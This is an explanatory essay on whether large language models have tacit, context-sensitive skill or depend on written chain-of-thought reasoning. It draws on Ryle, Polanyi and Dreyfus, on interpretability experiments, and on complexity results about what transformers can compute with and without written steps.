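# Whether large language models have context-sensitive skill or only verbalised step-by-step reasoning

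## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, after which it can answer questions, write software and solve mathematical problems. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what kind of competence this training produces. One view is that the model acquires something like a practised person's skill, which no set of rules captures. Another is that it does well only to the extent that it writes out its reasoning step by step. A third is that skill cannot be conveyed through text at all. These terms come from an older debate about people, who can often do things well without being able to explain how, and can also work through problems in explicit steps.

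### Doing a thing and stating how

Ordering adjectives in English is a simple example of a skill that native speakers use without effort, though few could state the rule they follow. Merriam-Webster's *Putting Adjectives in the Right Order* asks readers to describe a house with the words green, old and big, and predicts that they will say "big, old, green house". It quotes the writer Mark Forsyth's version of the rule, in which the order is opinion, size, age, shape, colour, origin, material, purpose, and then the noun.

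Linguists have not settled on the rule either, even though fluent speakers loosely follow a pattern. In *Subjectivity Predicts Adjective Ordering Preferences* (2017), Scontras, Degen and Goodman proposed that the order depends on meaning, with more subjective adjectives placed farther from the noun. People are more likely to disagree about whether a box is big than about whether it is blue, so "big" comes first in "the big blue box". Subjectivity ratings accounted for 85% of the variation in how natural the orders sounded across 26 common adjectives, but only 51% across a broader set of 78. Leivada (2022) found that people readily accept orders that break the supposed rule, and take no longer to process them.

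Ayliff (2006), in *Knowledge Sources in L2 Learning*, measured the gap between doing and stating at a South African university. Sixty students who had passed school English at first-language level, 27 of them native speakers, received twenty sentences, each with a mistake underlined. They had to correct each mistake and write down the rule it broke. They corrected 94% of the mistakes and gave the right rule for 24%. Where they gave a wrong rule or none, they still made the right correction about 92% of the time. When Ayliff gave the same students a list of fifty rules to choose from, they picked the right one in 51% of cases. Ayliff suggests that some of this knowledge had once been explicit and that practice had made it harder to recall. The students may also have simply looked for a rule that fitted a correction they had already made, but in either case, how much people can state depends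 a good deal on how they are asked.

In the opposite case, a learner knows the rule but lacks the ability. The philosopher Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, imagines a foreign scholar who has mastered the theory of English grammar but still speaks less grammatically than an English child. Learners who memorise the order of adjectives have a similar problem. As The Christian Science Monitor's *Explaining the ‘royal order’ of adjective placement* points out, they must also decide which category each adjective belongs to, and knowing the order does not help with that. This gap hardly appeared in Ayliff's test, where students who stated the right rule nearly always made the right correction. But they were writing with unlimited time, which a learner in mid-conversation does not have.

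### Know-how, knowing-that and tacit knowledge

The standard names for the two cases, know-how and knowing-that, come from Ryle's (1945) lecture *Knowing How and Knowing That*. Ryle complained that philosophers had studied how people discover facts but neglected how they master methods. Knowing-that is knowledge of a fact that one can state in a sentence, such as that Turin is in Italy. Know-how is the ability to do something well, whether or not one can say how it is done. Ryle illustrated the difference with a clever chess player who teaches a weak opponent every rule and tactical maxim. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them but still plays badly, because he does not see which maxim suits the position or how to apply it.

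Ryle held that a skilled person not only performs well but also notices lapses, corrects them and builds on successes. He would therefore not credit know-how to a clock that keeps good time or a circus seal that does its tricks flawlessly. A single right answer is also very weak evidence of know-how. A parrot may squawk "Socrates is mortal" just after someone has spoken the premises, and a schoolboy thinking about cricket may recite by rote the answer to a multiplication that another boy works out. Distinguishing such cases from skill requires watching a range of performances, preferably including some where the situation is new or something goes wrong.

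Philosophers disagree about whether know-how and knowing-that are separate kinds of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes a revival of intellectualism, the view that know-how is itself knowledge of facts. Ryle had attacked this view with a well-known regress argument. On a simple version, knowing how to swim means knowing, about some particular way of swimming, that it is a way to swim. The obvious objection is that a pupil can know such a fact without knowing how to swim. An instructor might point at a swimmer and truthfully tell the pupil, "You could swim like that." Intellectualists commonly reply that the swimmer knows the same fact in a distinctively practical way, but some critics suspect that "in a practical way" just means "with know-how".

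Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, objects that much of this dispute rests on a misreading of Ryle. Ordinary speakers use "knows how" and "knows that" almost interchangeably. They can say that a trained dog knows how to sit on command or knows that it should. On Tanney's reading, Ryle gave the phrases a technical sense to distinguish acting intelligently without consulting instructions from consulting instructions in order to act. The question about language models concerns this distinction, which both sides of the dispute over intellectualism have to draw.

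The term tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, and means knowledge that guides performance while remaining unstated. Polanyi (1962) observed in *Tacit Knowing* that a cyclist may ride perfectly well with no idea, or an entirely wrong idea, of how he keeps his balance. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) gives the familiar version, "we can know more than we can tell". In Polanyi's account, people rely on many particulars in order to attend to the whole they make up. Someone may recognise a friend, for example, by features he could describe only in words that would fit millions of others. Attending to the particulars themselves tends to spoil the performance, as when a batsman looks at the bat and misses the ball.

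Polanyi distinguished the tacit from the unconscious, and two experiments he cites show why the difference matters. In one, psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects came to expect the shock at the right moments, yet named the wrong syllables when questioned. Once someone had identified the syllables, however, people could observe them easily. In the other, people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel, so questioning them could not have revealed it.

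### Three marks of context-sensitive skill

Context-sensitive skill is know-how that adjusts to features of a situation that no stated rule lists in advance. It has three distinguishing characteristics, all of which come from Ryle and Polanyi.

Skill does not require stated steps. Ryle gives the example of a wit, who makes good jokes and spots bad ones without a recipe for either. A boy can also learn chess without hearing the rules, by watching which moves other players allow.

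Context-sensitive skill adjusts to circumstances that no rule lists. Any maxim is general, so it cannot fit every detail of a case, and a soldier who endorses all of Clausewitz's principles of strategy still has to see what they require on a particular day. Ryle's mountaineer, crossing icy rocks in the dark in a high wind, tests his footing, saves effort and keeps any new technique that works. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus later made this kind of adjustment central to his account of expertise.

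Context-sensitive skill can exceed what its owner can say. Polanyi's cyclist, for example, keeps his balance without being able to explain how. But some skilled people can explain what they do, and a chess master who explains every move still has the skill.

Something can have one of these marks without having them all. Reciting a multiplication table learned by rote requires no stated steps, but it does not adjust to circumstances. A trained circus seal also does more than it can say. Adjustment separates skill from drill, but it is the hardest mark to test in a system trained on a large share of everything people have written, because the tester has to find circumstances that the training text did not already cover.

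### How a language model produces text

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. It computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the tokens so far. A selection procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text.

Each such run is a forward pass. The model converts every token into a long list of numbers and sends the lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen of them. In the standard design, the transformer, each layer performs two operations. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a further operation then transforms the numbers at each position separately. The layer adds its results to what it received:

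new list = old list + the layer's contribution

Later layers work on the accumulated output of earlier ones. The numbers computed along the way, called activations, carry the model's intermediate results. They change with every input, unlike the model's weights, the numbers that are fixed by training and determine what each layer computes. After the last layer, the model uses the list of numbers at the final position to compute the probabilities for the next token.

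Because the stack has a fixed number of layers, the model can perform only a limited number of operations one after another before it must produce a token. Writing loosens that limit because each new token enters the next forward pass at the bottom of the stack, where all the layers can work on it. Later positions can also use activations from earlier ones, but in the standard design each layer can draw only on results from the layers beneath it. A result from the top of the stack can therefore return to the bottom only through a written token.

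This is why people have models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers usually call this written reasoning chain of thought. For example, to work out when a train arrives if it leaves at 9:40 and takes 85 minutes, a model may write that the first hour takes it to 10:40 and the remaining 25 minutes take it to 11:05. Users of earlier models often had to ask for these steps or supply an example of them. Reasoning models write them without being asked, and at much greater length, because of reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, an automatic checker or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the tokens in high-scoring attempts more probable. The resulting chains can run to thousands of tokens and include checks, false starts and corrections.

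The score often depends only on the final answer, so it does not guarantee that the chain of thought describes the computation behind that answer. A chain's faithfulness is the degree to which it describes that computation.

### Tools for looking inside

Anyone can read a chain of thought. Activations are just as open to inspection, but they need interpreting, and researchers have developed several ways to do this. One example to test is a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet", which a competent model should continue with "are" rather than "is".

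In probing, a researcher trains a small, separate program to predict a property from the model's activations, in this case whether the subject is singular or plural. If the program succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it.

In ablation, a researcher disables a component of the model, typically by setting its output to zero or to an average value, and checks whether the model now writes "is". A new error suggests that the component contributed to the right answer, but disabling a component that contributed doesn't always cause an error, because other components sometimes make up for the loss.

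In activation patching, a researcher also runs the model on "The key to the cabinet" and copies selected activations from that run into the same place in the original run. If the verb switches to the singular, the copied activations carried the subject's number in a form the model uses.

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model's internal features influence one another, from the input tokens to the output, for one prompt. Researchers usually compute it from a simplified stand-in for the model, so they check it by intervening in the original model.

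### What the "either/or" hides

The choice between skill and verbalised steps conflates whether the model writes its steps down with whether it takes any steps that it could put into words. Ryle made a similar point about arithmetic. A boy who does a sum in his head may go through exactly the same steps as a boy who does it on paper. Working silently is convenient, but it does not make his thinking different in kind.

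A model could reach the answer about the train that arrives at 11:05 in three ways. It may write "10:40" as an intermediate step and then use it. It may instead write only the answer, but represent 10:40 in its activations as an intermediate result that it would put into words if the occasion arose. Such an internal state is a reportable representation, and steps of this kind are one form of unwritten reasoning, which covers any intermediate steps that the model computes but never writes. Finally, the model may compute the answer without using reportable representations. For instance, many rough estimates and partial matches might jointly determine the answer, with none of them corresponding to anything the model could mention. This is automatic processing, and its nearest human parallel is Polanyi's unfelt twitch.

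Automatic processing is the kind that most resembles a fluent speaker's grammar. A model that answers at once without showing any working might be using it, but might equally be working silently through the kind of steps that the boy with the pencil writes down. A model could write a full page of working when automatic processing had already determined its answer. It could also combine the two, by writing out a chain of steps and computing each one automatically.

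Asking the model how it reached its answer will not distinguish these cases, because the model, like a student choosing from Ayliff's list of rules, could give an account that fits the answer whether or not it describes what happened. A better test is to change a written step, or the activations that seem to hold an unwritten one, and see whether the answer changes too.

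## The view that models have skill that no rules capture

The idea that no set of rules can fully capture intelligent behaviour entered AI research as an objection to the field's early approach. From the mid-1950s, leading researchers tried to build intelligence by writing down facts and rules as symbols for a computer to manipulate. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, whose early programs proved theorems in logic, held that such symbol manipulation was necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who taught at MIT in the 1960s, thought the project would fail. His reasons are now a large part of the case that language models have skill.

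### Dreyfus's case against rules

Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, attacks the assumption that formal rules can capture all non-arbitrary behaviour and let a computer reproduce it. One of his examples is the sentence "The idea is in the pen". In a conversation about promising authors, a listener notices that the phrase is odd but understands it at once. An idea has no size, so a program with rules about the sizes of things that fit into playpens, pig pens and fountain pens could only reject the sentence or guess.

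A programmer could add a rule for stretching the meaning of "in". Dreyfus replies that speakers could break that rule too and still be understood from context, so the programmer would need another rule, and so on without end. This regress assumes that speakers can break rules at every level and still be understood, which Dreyfus says only seems intuitively obvious.

The mathematician Alan Turing had already considered an objection of this sort. He conceded that nobody could write rules telling a person what to do in every circumstance, but thought there might still be laws describing what the person will in fact do. Dreyfus thought this confused two kinds of law. The brain presumably obeys the laws of physics and chemistry, and a large enough computer could in principle solve the equations. But that computer would be processing information about brain chemistry, and it might have no rules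 about chess or pens, which are the kind early AI needed.

A language model is a computer program, so its weights and the arithmetic of its layers give a complete formal description of how it computes the probability of each next token. Anyone who thinks that no rules capture its skill must therefore mean rules about the subject matter, such as how to order adjectives or when to attack a king in chess.

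Dreyfus's critics thought he had concluded that no algorithm could do the job because he could not imagine how one would work. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, made this complaint about an earlier version of Dreyfus's critique. Both men were partly right. Computer programs now interpret sentences like the one about the pen without difficulty, but not because programmers wrote better rules about pens.

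### From novice to expert

Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, who worked on operations research, later described five stages through which a person moves from following rules to doing without them.

A novice applies rules to features that anyone can recognise without experience. A new driver watches the speedometer and keeps to the speed limit regardless of traffic. An advanced beginner starts to recognise things that only experience reveals and applies maxims to them, such as "attack a weakened king's side" in chess. A competent person chooses a plan and attends to whatever is relevant to it. At the fourth stage, proficiency, people immediately see what kind of situation they are in but still have to decide how to respond. A proficient driver senses that the car is going too fast for a wet bend, then considers whether to brake or just ease off the accelerator. An expert driver lifts their foot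 off the accelerator without deliberating.

The Dreyfus brothers thought that experts deliberate when a situation is unfamiliar, or to test and refine an intuition. Critics object that strong chess players spend a good deal of time deliberately searching through future moves. Stuart Dreyfus regarded chess as a special case, because a player can take in an imagined position as completely as the one on the board. Critics also object that there is little evidence for separate stages of skill.

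A more serious difficulty is that the account relies on how expertise feels. When chess players reported zeroing in on a promising part of the board, researchers in Newell and Simon's tradition supposed that the players had counted through the alternatives unconsciously. Dreyfus objected that nothing in the players' experience supported this. But Polanyi's subjects learned to silence a noise with a twitch they could not feel, which suggests that experience may reveal little about what produces a performance. An expert who is aware of no rules may have none, or may be following them unconsciously.

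### Why learning from examples seems to escape

Dreyfus aimed his argument at designers who have to list the relevant features and rules in advance. Frank Rosenblatt had already proposed doing without such a list in the 1950s. He thought it would be easier to specify a simple network of artificial neurons and let it acquire the behaviour than to specify the behaviour first. His perceptron learned to sort patterns by adjusting the strengths of its connections.

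In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe how this approach lost out. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that single-layer perceptrons could not compute certain functions without absurdly large resources. Many researchers took this as evidence against neural networks generally, although the theorems did not cover networks with more layers. Researchers had returned to multi-layer networks by the 1980s, and the Dreyfus brothers thought these might solve the problem of common sense, which had defeated those trying to write rules for it.

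Dreyfus and Dreyfus use everyday physics as an example. Attempts to write down what a child knows about liquids and solids had produced either rules that required further common sense to understand, or formulas too complex for a child to plausibly know. They suggest that the child has no theory, and instead learns through years of pouring, spilling and stacking to recognise typical cases and respond to them in typical ways. This know-how consists of knowing what to do in a vast number of special cases, and a network that learns from examples might acquire it in a similar way.

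A language model learns from far more examples than any child, and nobody gives it a list of relevant features. This removes the need for a person to state the rules, but the model may still use rules. The brothers noted that the units between a network's input and output may, but need not, stand for features a person would recognise, so a network could discover rules for itself. Some of a language model's examples also state rules outright, because its training text includes grammar books, chess manuals and physics textbooks. Dreyfus thought that human skill depends on having a body and a stake in the outcome, so he would not have credited a model with such skill merely because it had learned from examples.

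### The argument from expert systems

The strongest recent statement of the no-rules view is by Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*. Cheng compares language models with expert systems, programs popular in the 1980s that applied IF-THEN rules which engineers had drawn from interviews with specialists. The argument is a proof by contradiction:

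1. Suppose that someone could fully explain a language model.
2. A full explanation would be a set of human-readable rules that completely describes the model's behaviour on all inputs.
3. Such a set of rules is functionally equivalent to an expert system.
4. History has shown that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So the set of rules cannot cover everything the model can do.
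6. This contradicts the supposition.

Cheng concludes that a model's valuable abilities are exactly the ones that discrete rules cannot capture. Expert systems had already achieved what such rules could do, and that proved insufficient.

The argument depends on using "expert system" in two senses. In step 3 it means any set of readable rules, whatever its size or origin. But the history behind step 4 concerns the systems that engineers built by asking specialists what they knew. That history shows that people could not write the rules out by hand, roughly as Polanyi would have predicted, but not that no such rules exist. If someone extracted a complete set of rules from a language model, it would count as an expert system under step 3 and would be as capable as the model, so step 4 would be false. The argument assumes its conclusion if it rules out such an extraction in advance.

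In one sense, a complete set of rules exists. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 100,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰, different inputs that are exactly 100 tokens long. In principle, a table could list each input beside the probabilities that the model computes for the next token. Each line would be a readable rule, and together the lines would completely describe the model's behaviour on those inputs. Nobody could write such a table, since the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The interesting claim is therefore that no set of rules short enough for people to use covers what the model does.

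Cheng explicitly rejects this weaker reading. Cheng says the structure of tacit knowledge makes it impossible to write down, however much space the writer has. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. His best wrist angle depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he has used, which depends on his earlier wrist angle. Cheng calls this continuous coupling and argues that separate IF-THEN rules cannot express it.

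Separate rules for each variable would serve Cook Ding badly, but explicit statements can also describe how variables depend on each other. The equation x² + y² = 1, for example, describes a circle by stating exactly how each coordinate constrains the other. Coupling between variables therefore does not by itself prevent an explicit description. A mismatch between continuous skill and discrete description also cannot be what makes language models hard to explain, because a computer stores each weight as one of a finite number of values.

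Cheng's watermelon example is better. No ordinary geometric term describes a watermelon's shape precisely, yet anyone can see that it looks more like a cantaloupe than a banana. Language models represent words as long lists of numbers and can compare two words for similarity without a definition of either. This could plausibly let a system respond sensibly to a case that no rule mentions, though the same system could still use rules elsewhere.

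Cheng considers three ways someone might still get a full explanation: language models might explain themselves, a larger system might explain a smaller one, or people and models might work together. Cheng uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue against self-explanation and the joint effort. But that theorem concerns which statements a consistent formal system can prove, and it does not stop a system from containing a full description of itself. Programmers have long written programs that print their own source code. Cheng objects to the larger system because someone would then have to explain that system as well. But one system can explain another without being explained first, just as a watchmaker can explain a watch without first explaining the watchmaker's brain.

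Even if no set of rules captured everything a model does, rules might still account for its most useful abilities and miss only its quirks. An ability can be valuable even when explicit rules fully explain it, as with multiplication on a pocket calculator.

The view can still be defended as a more modest empirical claim, that short descriptions will leave out much of what language models do well. Cheng cites a theorem from another paper that gives this claim some support. According to the theorem, any explanation significantly simpler than a model must be wrong about some inputs. Researchers have to find out for each ability how many inputs such an explanation gets wrong, and whether they matter.

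### Unstated rules and Davies's three conditions

People's behaviour can follow a rule that none of them can state. Few English speakers could state the link between how subjective an adjective is and where it goes in a series of adjectives, but that was not evidence that no such link existed.

But a rule can fit what a system does without playing any part in how the system does it. The philosopher W. V. Quine raised this problem for Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers have tacit knowledge of grammar. Many sets of rules can fit the same behaviour, so the claim that one of them guides a speaker needs further support. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs, which may conform equally to a rule about pointy and floppy ears and to a rule about slitted and round pupils.

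In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies proposed a way to tell the difference. He defined tacit knowledge, more strictly than Polanyi, as internal causal structure that mirrors a rule the system never states. It falls between explicit knowledge, where a system stores a rule and looks it up, and mere conformity, where its behaviour happens to match the rule. Budding explains Davies's three conditions for tacit knowledge with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin".

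The first condition, semantic description, is that the network's inputs and outputs must represent something, so that an observer can group them by meaning. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, you have to travel to" belong together because the correct completion of both depends on where the tower is.

Causal systematicity is the central condition, and it requires the processing inside the network to follow the same grouping. The network must use one mechanism, which Davies called a causal common factor, to process all the sentences about the Eiffel Tower, and another for those about the Brandenburg Gate. A network that had memorised each sentence separately could give identical answers without meeting this condition. An experimenter can tell the two kinds of network apart because altering a common factor changes every answer that depends on it, while altering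 a memorised entry changes only one.

The third condition, syntactic structure (unrelated to grammar here), explains how the right mechanism gets engaged. Davies meant that the representations of all the inputs in a group must share some physical property that determines how the network processes them, such as one unit that is active whenever the Eiffel Tower comes up.

Davies thought that the neural networks researchers were then studying failed the third condition. They represent a word as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern shifts with the context. "Coffee" in "a cup of coffee" and "coffee" in "drinking coffee" produce somewhat different patterns, with no element that both must share. Without a shared element, nothing guarantees that the same mechanism handles both, so the network also lacks causal systematicity.

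### Budding's case for language models

Budding accepts the first two conditions and relaxes the third. Language models represent words that have similar meanings with similar lists of numbers. Budding thinks this similarity is enough to steer related inputs towards the same processing, even when their representations are not identical.

The concession may be larger than necessary for some inputs. In the standard design, a token starts with the same list of numbers wherever it occurs, and later layers alter the list according to context. Two sentences that contain the word "Eiffel" therefore share a property of the kind Davies wanted, at least at the start. The relaxed condition is needed for paraphrases that share no important words. Their similarity is a matter of degree and does not by itself ensure that the same mechanism processes them, so that has to be shown by experiment.

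For this, Budding cites 2022 work by Kevin Meng and colleagues. They first disrupted a model's activations so that it no longer completed a factual sentence correctly, then restored them a few at a time to see which ones brought the correct answer back. These were largely in the middle layers, in the part of each layer that transforms every position separately. Meng and colleagues then altered the weights at one such place so that the model associated the Eiffel Tower with Rome instead of Paris. The change usually also affected paraphrases of the sentence and mostly did not affect unrelated facts, as should happen if the model relies on a causal common factor rather than a separately memorised sentence.

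Budding calls this evidence preliminary for several reasons. Some edits failed to spread to paraphrases or disturbed other facts, perhaps because the same units take part in many processes. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that edits worked about as well elsewhere in the model as at the places the restoration method had identified, so an experimenter may be able to write a new fact into a layer that did not store the old one. The mechanism may also be spread over several layers. GPT-J, the model Budding discusses, was already an early one when the paper appeared.

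The experiment also concerns facts, which are the easiest case for Davies's account. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" is a piece of knowing-that with clear boundaries, and anyone can state it. It is less obvious what common factor would underlie telling a good joke from a bad one. Budding's evidence makes it credible that language models have rule-like structure for some of what they know, but it shows little about how far that structure extends into skill.

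Budding and Cheng could also agree more than their conclusions suggest. Davies did not require people to be able to describe a common factor in words. Budding distinguishes structure that is merely hard for an observer to find from structure that cannot be meaningfully described even in principle. A model with the second kind would meet Davies's conditions for tacit knowledge, and Cheng would still be right that nobody could write down what it had learned.

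### Instrumental knowledge

Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, offer a description that falls between these positions. They credit language models with instrumental knowledge, which a system has because of a set of abilities. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the current task from the preceding text. The abbreviation "TL;DR", for example, signals that a summary is coming. The model then uses the inferred structure of the task to guide its predictions.

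Yildirim and Paul contrast this with worldly knowledge, in which a person grasps a fact using an internal model of how things in the world behave. Their example is two questions put to GPT-4 ten times each. The first was whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and GPT-4 chose the ball on the box every time. The second asked the same about a sphere and a cube, and GPT-4 chose the cube on the sphere eight times out of ten. A person who pictured the objects would see that the questions are the same. They suggest that GPT-4 may have compared how plausible the phrases were, which works for common phrases and fails for rarer ones. Two questions to one model from 2023 cannot establish this, but they illustrate how a general ability could depend on something other than the obvious rule.

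The two kinds of knowledge can overlap. Yildirim and Paul cite a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on more than a million randomly generated games of the board game Othello. Although nobody gave the model a board, the researchers could read the state of the board from its activations, and changing that internal board changed which moves the model predicted as legal. The evidence was much weaker for ordinary text. In one study of colour words, the similarities between a model's representations correlated at only about 0.2 with the similarities people perceive between the colours. Yildirim and Paul expect models to build detailed internal structure where it helps with common tasks in the training text, and coarser structure elsewhere.

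### What an interpretability study should find

These views lead to different expectations about what a model's internals will look like. If Davies's conditions hold, researchers who study how a model orders adjectives should find an internal quantity that it uses for adjectives in general, perhaps one that tracks subjectivity. Changing that quantity for "blue" should change where the model places the word in many phrases, without affecting the rest of its grammar. The model should use the same mechanism to place an invented adjective whose meaning the prompt explains.

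On the no-rules view, the order would come from many overlapping influences, most of them specific to particular words and combinations of words. Altering any one of them would have small, scattered effects. Yildirim and Paul's account suggests a mixture, in which shared mechanisms handle familiar phrasings but become unreliable as the wording gets rarer.

The no-rules view is harder to confirm than to refute. A compact mechanism behind a valuable ability would be a counterexample to Cheng's thesis, and researchers had reported candidates for several abilities, including addition, before Cheng's paper appeared. Researchers who find no such mechanism may just have poor tools, which is Papert's complaint again. A fairer test would measure how much of the model's behaviour a description accounts for as the description gets longer. If the ability is rule-like, a short description should predict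 most of what the model does, including on new inputs. Otherwise, accuracy should improve slowly and remain poor until the description is nearly as large as the relevant part of the model.

Rules might also capture only part of an ability. Researchers could find several mechanisms that they can each describe in a sentence, but no short description of how the model selects among them. Such a model would resemble Ryle's clever chess player, whose maxims anyone can memorise without learning when to apply each one.

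## The view that competence depends on the written steps

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive operations it can perform in a single pass. If each step of a problem depends on the one before, a long enough version of the problem will exceed that limit, so the model has to write down intermediate results and build on them. On the view this suggests, a model that answers at once can do only what fits into a single pass, and its long proofs and working programs depend on the text it writes along the way.

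Unlike the arguments of Dreyfus and Cheng, this one has a mathematical core, much of which researchers have proved.

### Following a ball through twenty swaps

Suppose five cups stand in a row at positions 1 to 5, with a ball under the cup at position 3. Someone swaps two cups at a time, twenty times. A language model receives the list of swaps and has to work out where the ball ends up.

| Swaps | Positions exchanged | Ball's position after each swap |
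|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 1↔3, 2↔5, 1↔4, 3↔5, 2↔4 | 1, 1, 4, 4, 2 |
| 6–10 | 1↔5, 2↔3, 3↔4, 1↔2, 3↔5 | 2, 3, 4, 4, 4 |
| 11–15 | 4↔5, 1↔4, 2↔4, 1↔3, 2↔5 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 2 |
| 16–20 | 3↔4, 1↔5, 2↔3, 1↔2, 3↔5 | 2, 2, 3, 3, 5 |

A model that writes the position after each swap only has to make one easy update at a time. At the eleventh swap, for example, it looks up the last position it wrote, 4, and the next swap, 4↔5, and writes 5. Twenty such updates give the final position, and a thousand swaps would take a thousand equally easy updates.

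To answer in one pass, the model has to work without the numbers in the last column. Only nine of the swaps move the ball, but the model cannot simply pick those out, because whether a swap moves the ball depends on the earlier swaps. For example, without the eleventh swap, the twelfth would move the ball to position 1, and the ball would finish at position 4 instead of 5.

Combining the swaps in pairs is faster than taking them in order. The first two swaps amount to a single rearrangement, which exchanges 1 with 3 and 2 with 5. The next two amount to another, which exchanges 1 with 4 and 3 with 5. Combining these gives one rearrangement for the first four swaps. It takes position 3 to position 4, where the table puts the ball after the fourth swap. A layer works on all positions in the text at once, so it could in principle combine many pairs simultaneously. Twenty swaps would become ten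 rearrangements, then five, three, two and one.

Twenty swaps therefore take five rounds of combining, a thousand take ten, and a million take twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly, but any given model has a fixed number of layers, so this method fails once the list is long enough. A cleverer method might still work for lists of any length.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, makes this question precise. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on earlier work that compares a forward pass with a circuit. A circuit sends a string of zeros and ones through a network of simple gates. Its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal can pass through between input and output.

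The relevant class of problems is TC⁰. Its circuits use AND, OR and NOT gates, together with majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. A gate can take any number of inputs, and longer problems can use more gates, up to some fixed power of the input's length. But the depth, which is the largest number of gates on any path from input to output, must stay the same however long the input is. These circuits can still count, sort and multiply long numbers.

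Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey these results in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* and outline why a forward pass cannot do more than TC⁰ allows. Researchers replace each operation inside a layer with a small circuit that does the same arithmetic, then connect these circuits in order. The construction needs majority gates because attention averages over many positions. The number of layers is fixed, so the depth of the whole circuit is fixed too. The proof assumes that the precision of the model's numbers grows with the logarithm of the input's length, so each number has roughly enough digits to record a position in the text.

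Following a ball under five cups is a problem in a class called NC¹. Each gate in an NC¹ circuit takes at most two inputs, but the circuit's depth may grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. The method of combining pairs fits this description. A 1989 theorem by David Barrington implies that the five-cup problem is among the hardest in NC¹, so a TC⁰ solution to it would yield TC⁰ solutions to every other problem in the class. With three or four cups, shortcuts let a circuit of fixed depth follow any number of swaps.

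### What writing adds

Merrill and Sabharwal then ask what changes when the model may write tokens before it answers. Let n be the length of the input and t(n) the number of tokens written. Their main result includes the following, where ⊆ means "is contained in":

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²)

CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing t(n) tokens. TIME(t(n)) is the set that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps. A transformer can therefore match a Turing machine by writing one token for each step. The right-hand side is an upper limit, ignoring logarithmic factors, on what the transformer can solve.

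The benefit of writing out steps depends on how the number of tokens written grows with the length of the input. If it grows only logarithmically, to about ten tokens for an input of a thousand, writing adds little, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete reasoning problem where so few tokens would help. If it grows linearly, in proportion to the input, the transformer can imitate any finite-state machine, which reads one symbol at a time and keeps track of which of a fixed number of states it is in. If it grows polynomially, as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

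In the proof of the left-hand side, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, which moves back and forth along a tape, reading and writing symbols. The transformer has no tape, so each token it writes records what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To work out the next step, the transformer adds up the past moves to find the machine's current position. It then finds the last time the machine was there and reads the symbol it left. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result: with T written steps, a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of size T can solve.

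These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction also uses a slightly idealised transformer, in which attention is split equally among some positions and is zero at the rest. They point out that a polynomial number of passes through a large model is likely to be impractical.

### The unproved assumption

The claim that a model has to write out steps to follow the ball depends on TC⁰ and NC¹ being different classes. If they were the same, some circuit of fixed depth could track the ball through any number of swaps. Complexity theorists generally believe they differ, but apparently nobody had proved it by early December 2026.

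In August 2026 Kolaitis and Sengupta listed it as unknown whether TC⁰ differs even from P, which is thought to be far larger than NC¹. A proof that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ would also have shown that TC⁰ ≠ P. *TC0 wires*, an entry on a website of open problems, shows how little is known. Any threshold circuit of depth d that determines whether its n-bit input contains an odd number of ones needs about n^(1 + 1/2.41^d) wires. At depth ten, that is only n^0.00015 times n.

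This conjecture does not seem to be among the several famous ones in complexity theory that AI systems proved that autumn. It is not among the forty theoretical computer science headings in Lance Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results that an OpenAI model produced by October. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that this theorem is about circuits that build polynomials by addition and multiplication, so it does not settle what majority gates can do.

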